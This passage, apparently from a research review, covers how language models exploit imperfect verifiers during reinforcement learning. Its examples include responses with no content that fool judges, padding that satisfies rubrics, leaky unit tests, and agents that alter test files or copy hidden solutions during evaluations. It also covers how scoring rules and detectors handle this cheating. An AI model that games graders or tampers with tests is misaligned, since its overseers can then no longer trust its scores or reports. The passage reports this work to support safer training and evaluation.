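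Huang and colleagues then replaced the small model with the version they had trained to match answers, which had higher precision and recall on a fixed set of responses. The best average with this verifier was only 55.6. To find out why, they had GPT-4o mark responses from the model being trained to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the trained verifier rose sharply, while the share of responses GPT-4o accepted fell. The model had learned to exploit the verifier, and its benchmark scores then collapsed. On another mathematics collection, the best average fell from 58.7 with the untrained verifier to 55.5 with the trained one.

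Some judge models accept responses that have no content, and a model in training can learn to produce such responses on its own. Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the untrained DeepSeek verifier when they probed it directly, but the model in training never exploited them. They suggest the model wasn't capable enough to find them, so a verifier that works for one model may fail for a stronger one. Chance also affects whether training collapses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs with the same judge collapsed.

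Whether a judge writes out its reasoning also seems to matter. In a test by Huang and colleagues, xVerify, which gives only a verdict, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout training. They argue that written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to steer the judge. They tested only one such verifier and trained only one model against it, so other judges that give only a verdict may be less resistant.

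In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for a level of accuracy at which a judge becomes useful for training. Their benchmark has 2,000 responses, half of them correct, to questions with reference answers. At least two people marked each response. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with four judge models and, separately, with Math-Verify.

| Judge model | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Effect of training with it |
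|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | Better |

The last column follows the interpretation in *Checking the Checkers*, which places the change in direction between 81% and 92%. The experiment included no judge between those values, so it can't locate the change more precisely, and the threshold might differ for another model or subject.

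The failure at 81% is hard to explain by random errors. Half of the benchmark's responses are correct, so an accuracy of 81% corresponds to a J of about 0.62. Models in the experiments with random errors still learned at much lower values of J. If the judge was about as accurate in training as on the benchmark, its errors probably followed a pattern. Yan and colleagues also attribute the damage to bias in weak judges' rewards.

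### Leaky tests that did little damage

Some systematic errors don't spoil training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied short Python problems from MBPP, a benchmark with about three unit tests per problem. These tests accept some wrong programs, and always the same ones. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds.

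The copy with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On 292 new problems, graded with the larger test sets, it ended 0.20 points behind the other copy. The 90% interval for that gap ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so the true difference could be zero. Both copies had improved. Judged by the larger test sets, 14.5% of rewarded programs were wrong in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. That share showed no clear upward trend, and it did not grow in an extension to 800 steps either.

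These errors probably did less damage because each one worked on a single problem. Writing "python" was rewarded on every sum, but a bug that slips past the tests for one problem is useless on the next. The reward also did little to favour bugs, since a wrong program that passed got the same reward as a correct program in the same group. The reward favoured wrong code alone only when every accepted program in a group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program. Zhang also sampled the untrained models and found that they already produced most of the same wrong outputs.

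The larger test sets were also sometimes wrong. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, only 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of a fault in the extra tests, an invalid input, a difference in convention or a time limit. Two other model families also showed little harm on new problems, but all three models had no more than about 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model or a much longer training run might still learn to exploit the tests.

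A developer can find the weak tests before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share predicted on which problems wrong programs would later be rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. During training, wrong programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on problems the check had flagged, and 2.1% on the rest.

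### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

Rubrics add a way to fail that a better judge can't fix. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak judge, in some runs and from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. Every 25 iterations, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. Three leading models from different companies then checked this list, and the researchers counted a new mark as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

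With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, which neither judge had used in training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

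The weak judge's mistakes resemble those that Peng and colleagues found in rubric evaluations. It accepted responses that met only half of a criterion, that didn't state something required, or that covered the right topic without making the right claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Training increased the number of these errors but hardly changed the proportion of each kind.

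Even training on the strong judge's rewards didn't produce responses that other judges preferred when they judged without the rubric. The three leading models favoured the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

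Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are part of the cause. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and only 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. A model can therefore earn points by adding facts and disclaimers, and loses little if some additions are wrong or irrelevant. This explanation is based on correlations, since the researchers didn't train a model with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each main setting only once, and the final comparison relied on judge models, which may share a bias against long responses.

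### Qwen models and mathematics

The evidence on training comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The synthesis found no studies that both trained agents to work over many steps and measured the verifier's errors.

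Tests on Qwen models may make a bad verifier look better than it is. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have strengthened a useful behavior that Qwen already had, or the test questions may have been in Qwen's earlier training data. When another team gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

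A study that trains only Qwen on old mathematics problems could therefore conclude that a poor verifier is good enough, even though the verifier contributed little to the gain. A study using only Qwen could also make a verifier look worse than it would with other models. After researchers trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, only two cheated heavily during reinforcement learning, and both were Qwen models.

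### Cheating during an evaluation

A model that has learned to exploit verifiers in training may do the same in an evaluation. It can also find its first exploit during the evaluation, because an agent with access to files and tools may be able to change the tests or find the answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

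An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It passes 30 honestly, fails 30 and passes 40 by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (30 of 60) if the evaluator discards the 40 cheating attempts. Under the first rule these tasks are beyond the agent's horizon, under the second they are well within it, and under the third they are exactly at it. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, moving the rate by 20 points can change the horizon by a large factor.

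A verifier that checks only the final result can't identify the 40 attempts, because a program the agent copied from a hidden solution may be identical to one it wrote itself, and both pass every test. Some cheating does leave a trace in the end state, such as an altered test file, and a program can check for that, but only if someone thought of the trick in advance. The transcript, the record of the agent's steps, shows where the solution came from. It also shows failed attempts to cheat, which look like ordinary failures in the final result.

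People still have to decide what counts as cheating and how to score it. An agent that opens a test file may be looking for the answers or checking what the task requires. If the instructions didn't forbid opening the file, two careful readers could classify the attempt differently. Publishing the score under each rule, as METR did with its three figures, shows readers how much the score depends on that decision.

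Reading every transcript takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in judge models and built a detector to find exploitation in the training responses. According to *Checking the Checkers*, an auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited a bias. Detection was much weaker on planted cheating by coding agents. A language model's macro F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but stayed at 0.4 or below for cheats that depended on the meaning of the code.

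Reading transcripts also does little to catch wrong answers that a model reached without cheating. Zhang's wrong programs contained no sign of cheating, so only better tests could expose them. Protecting the tests better can also reduce cheating. In one study in the synthesis, 13 leading models exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of attempts. Securing the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.
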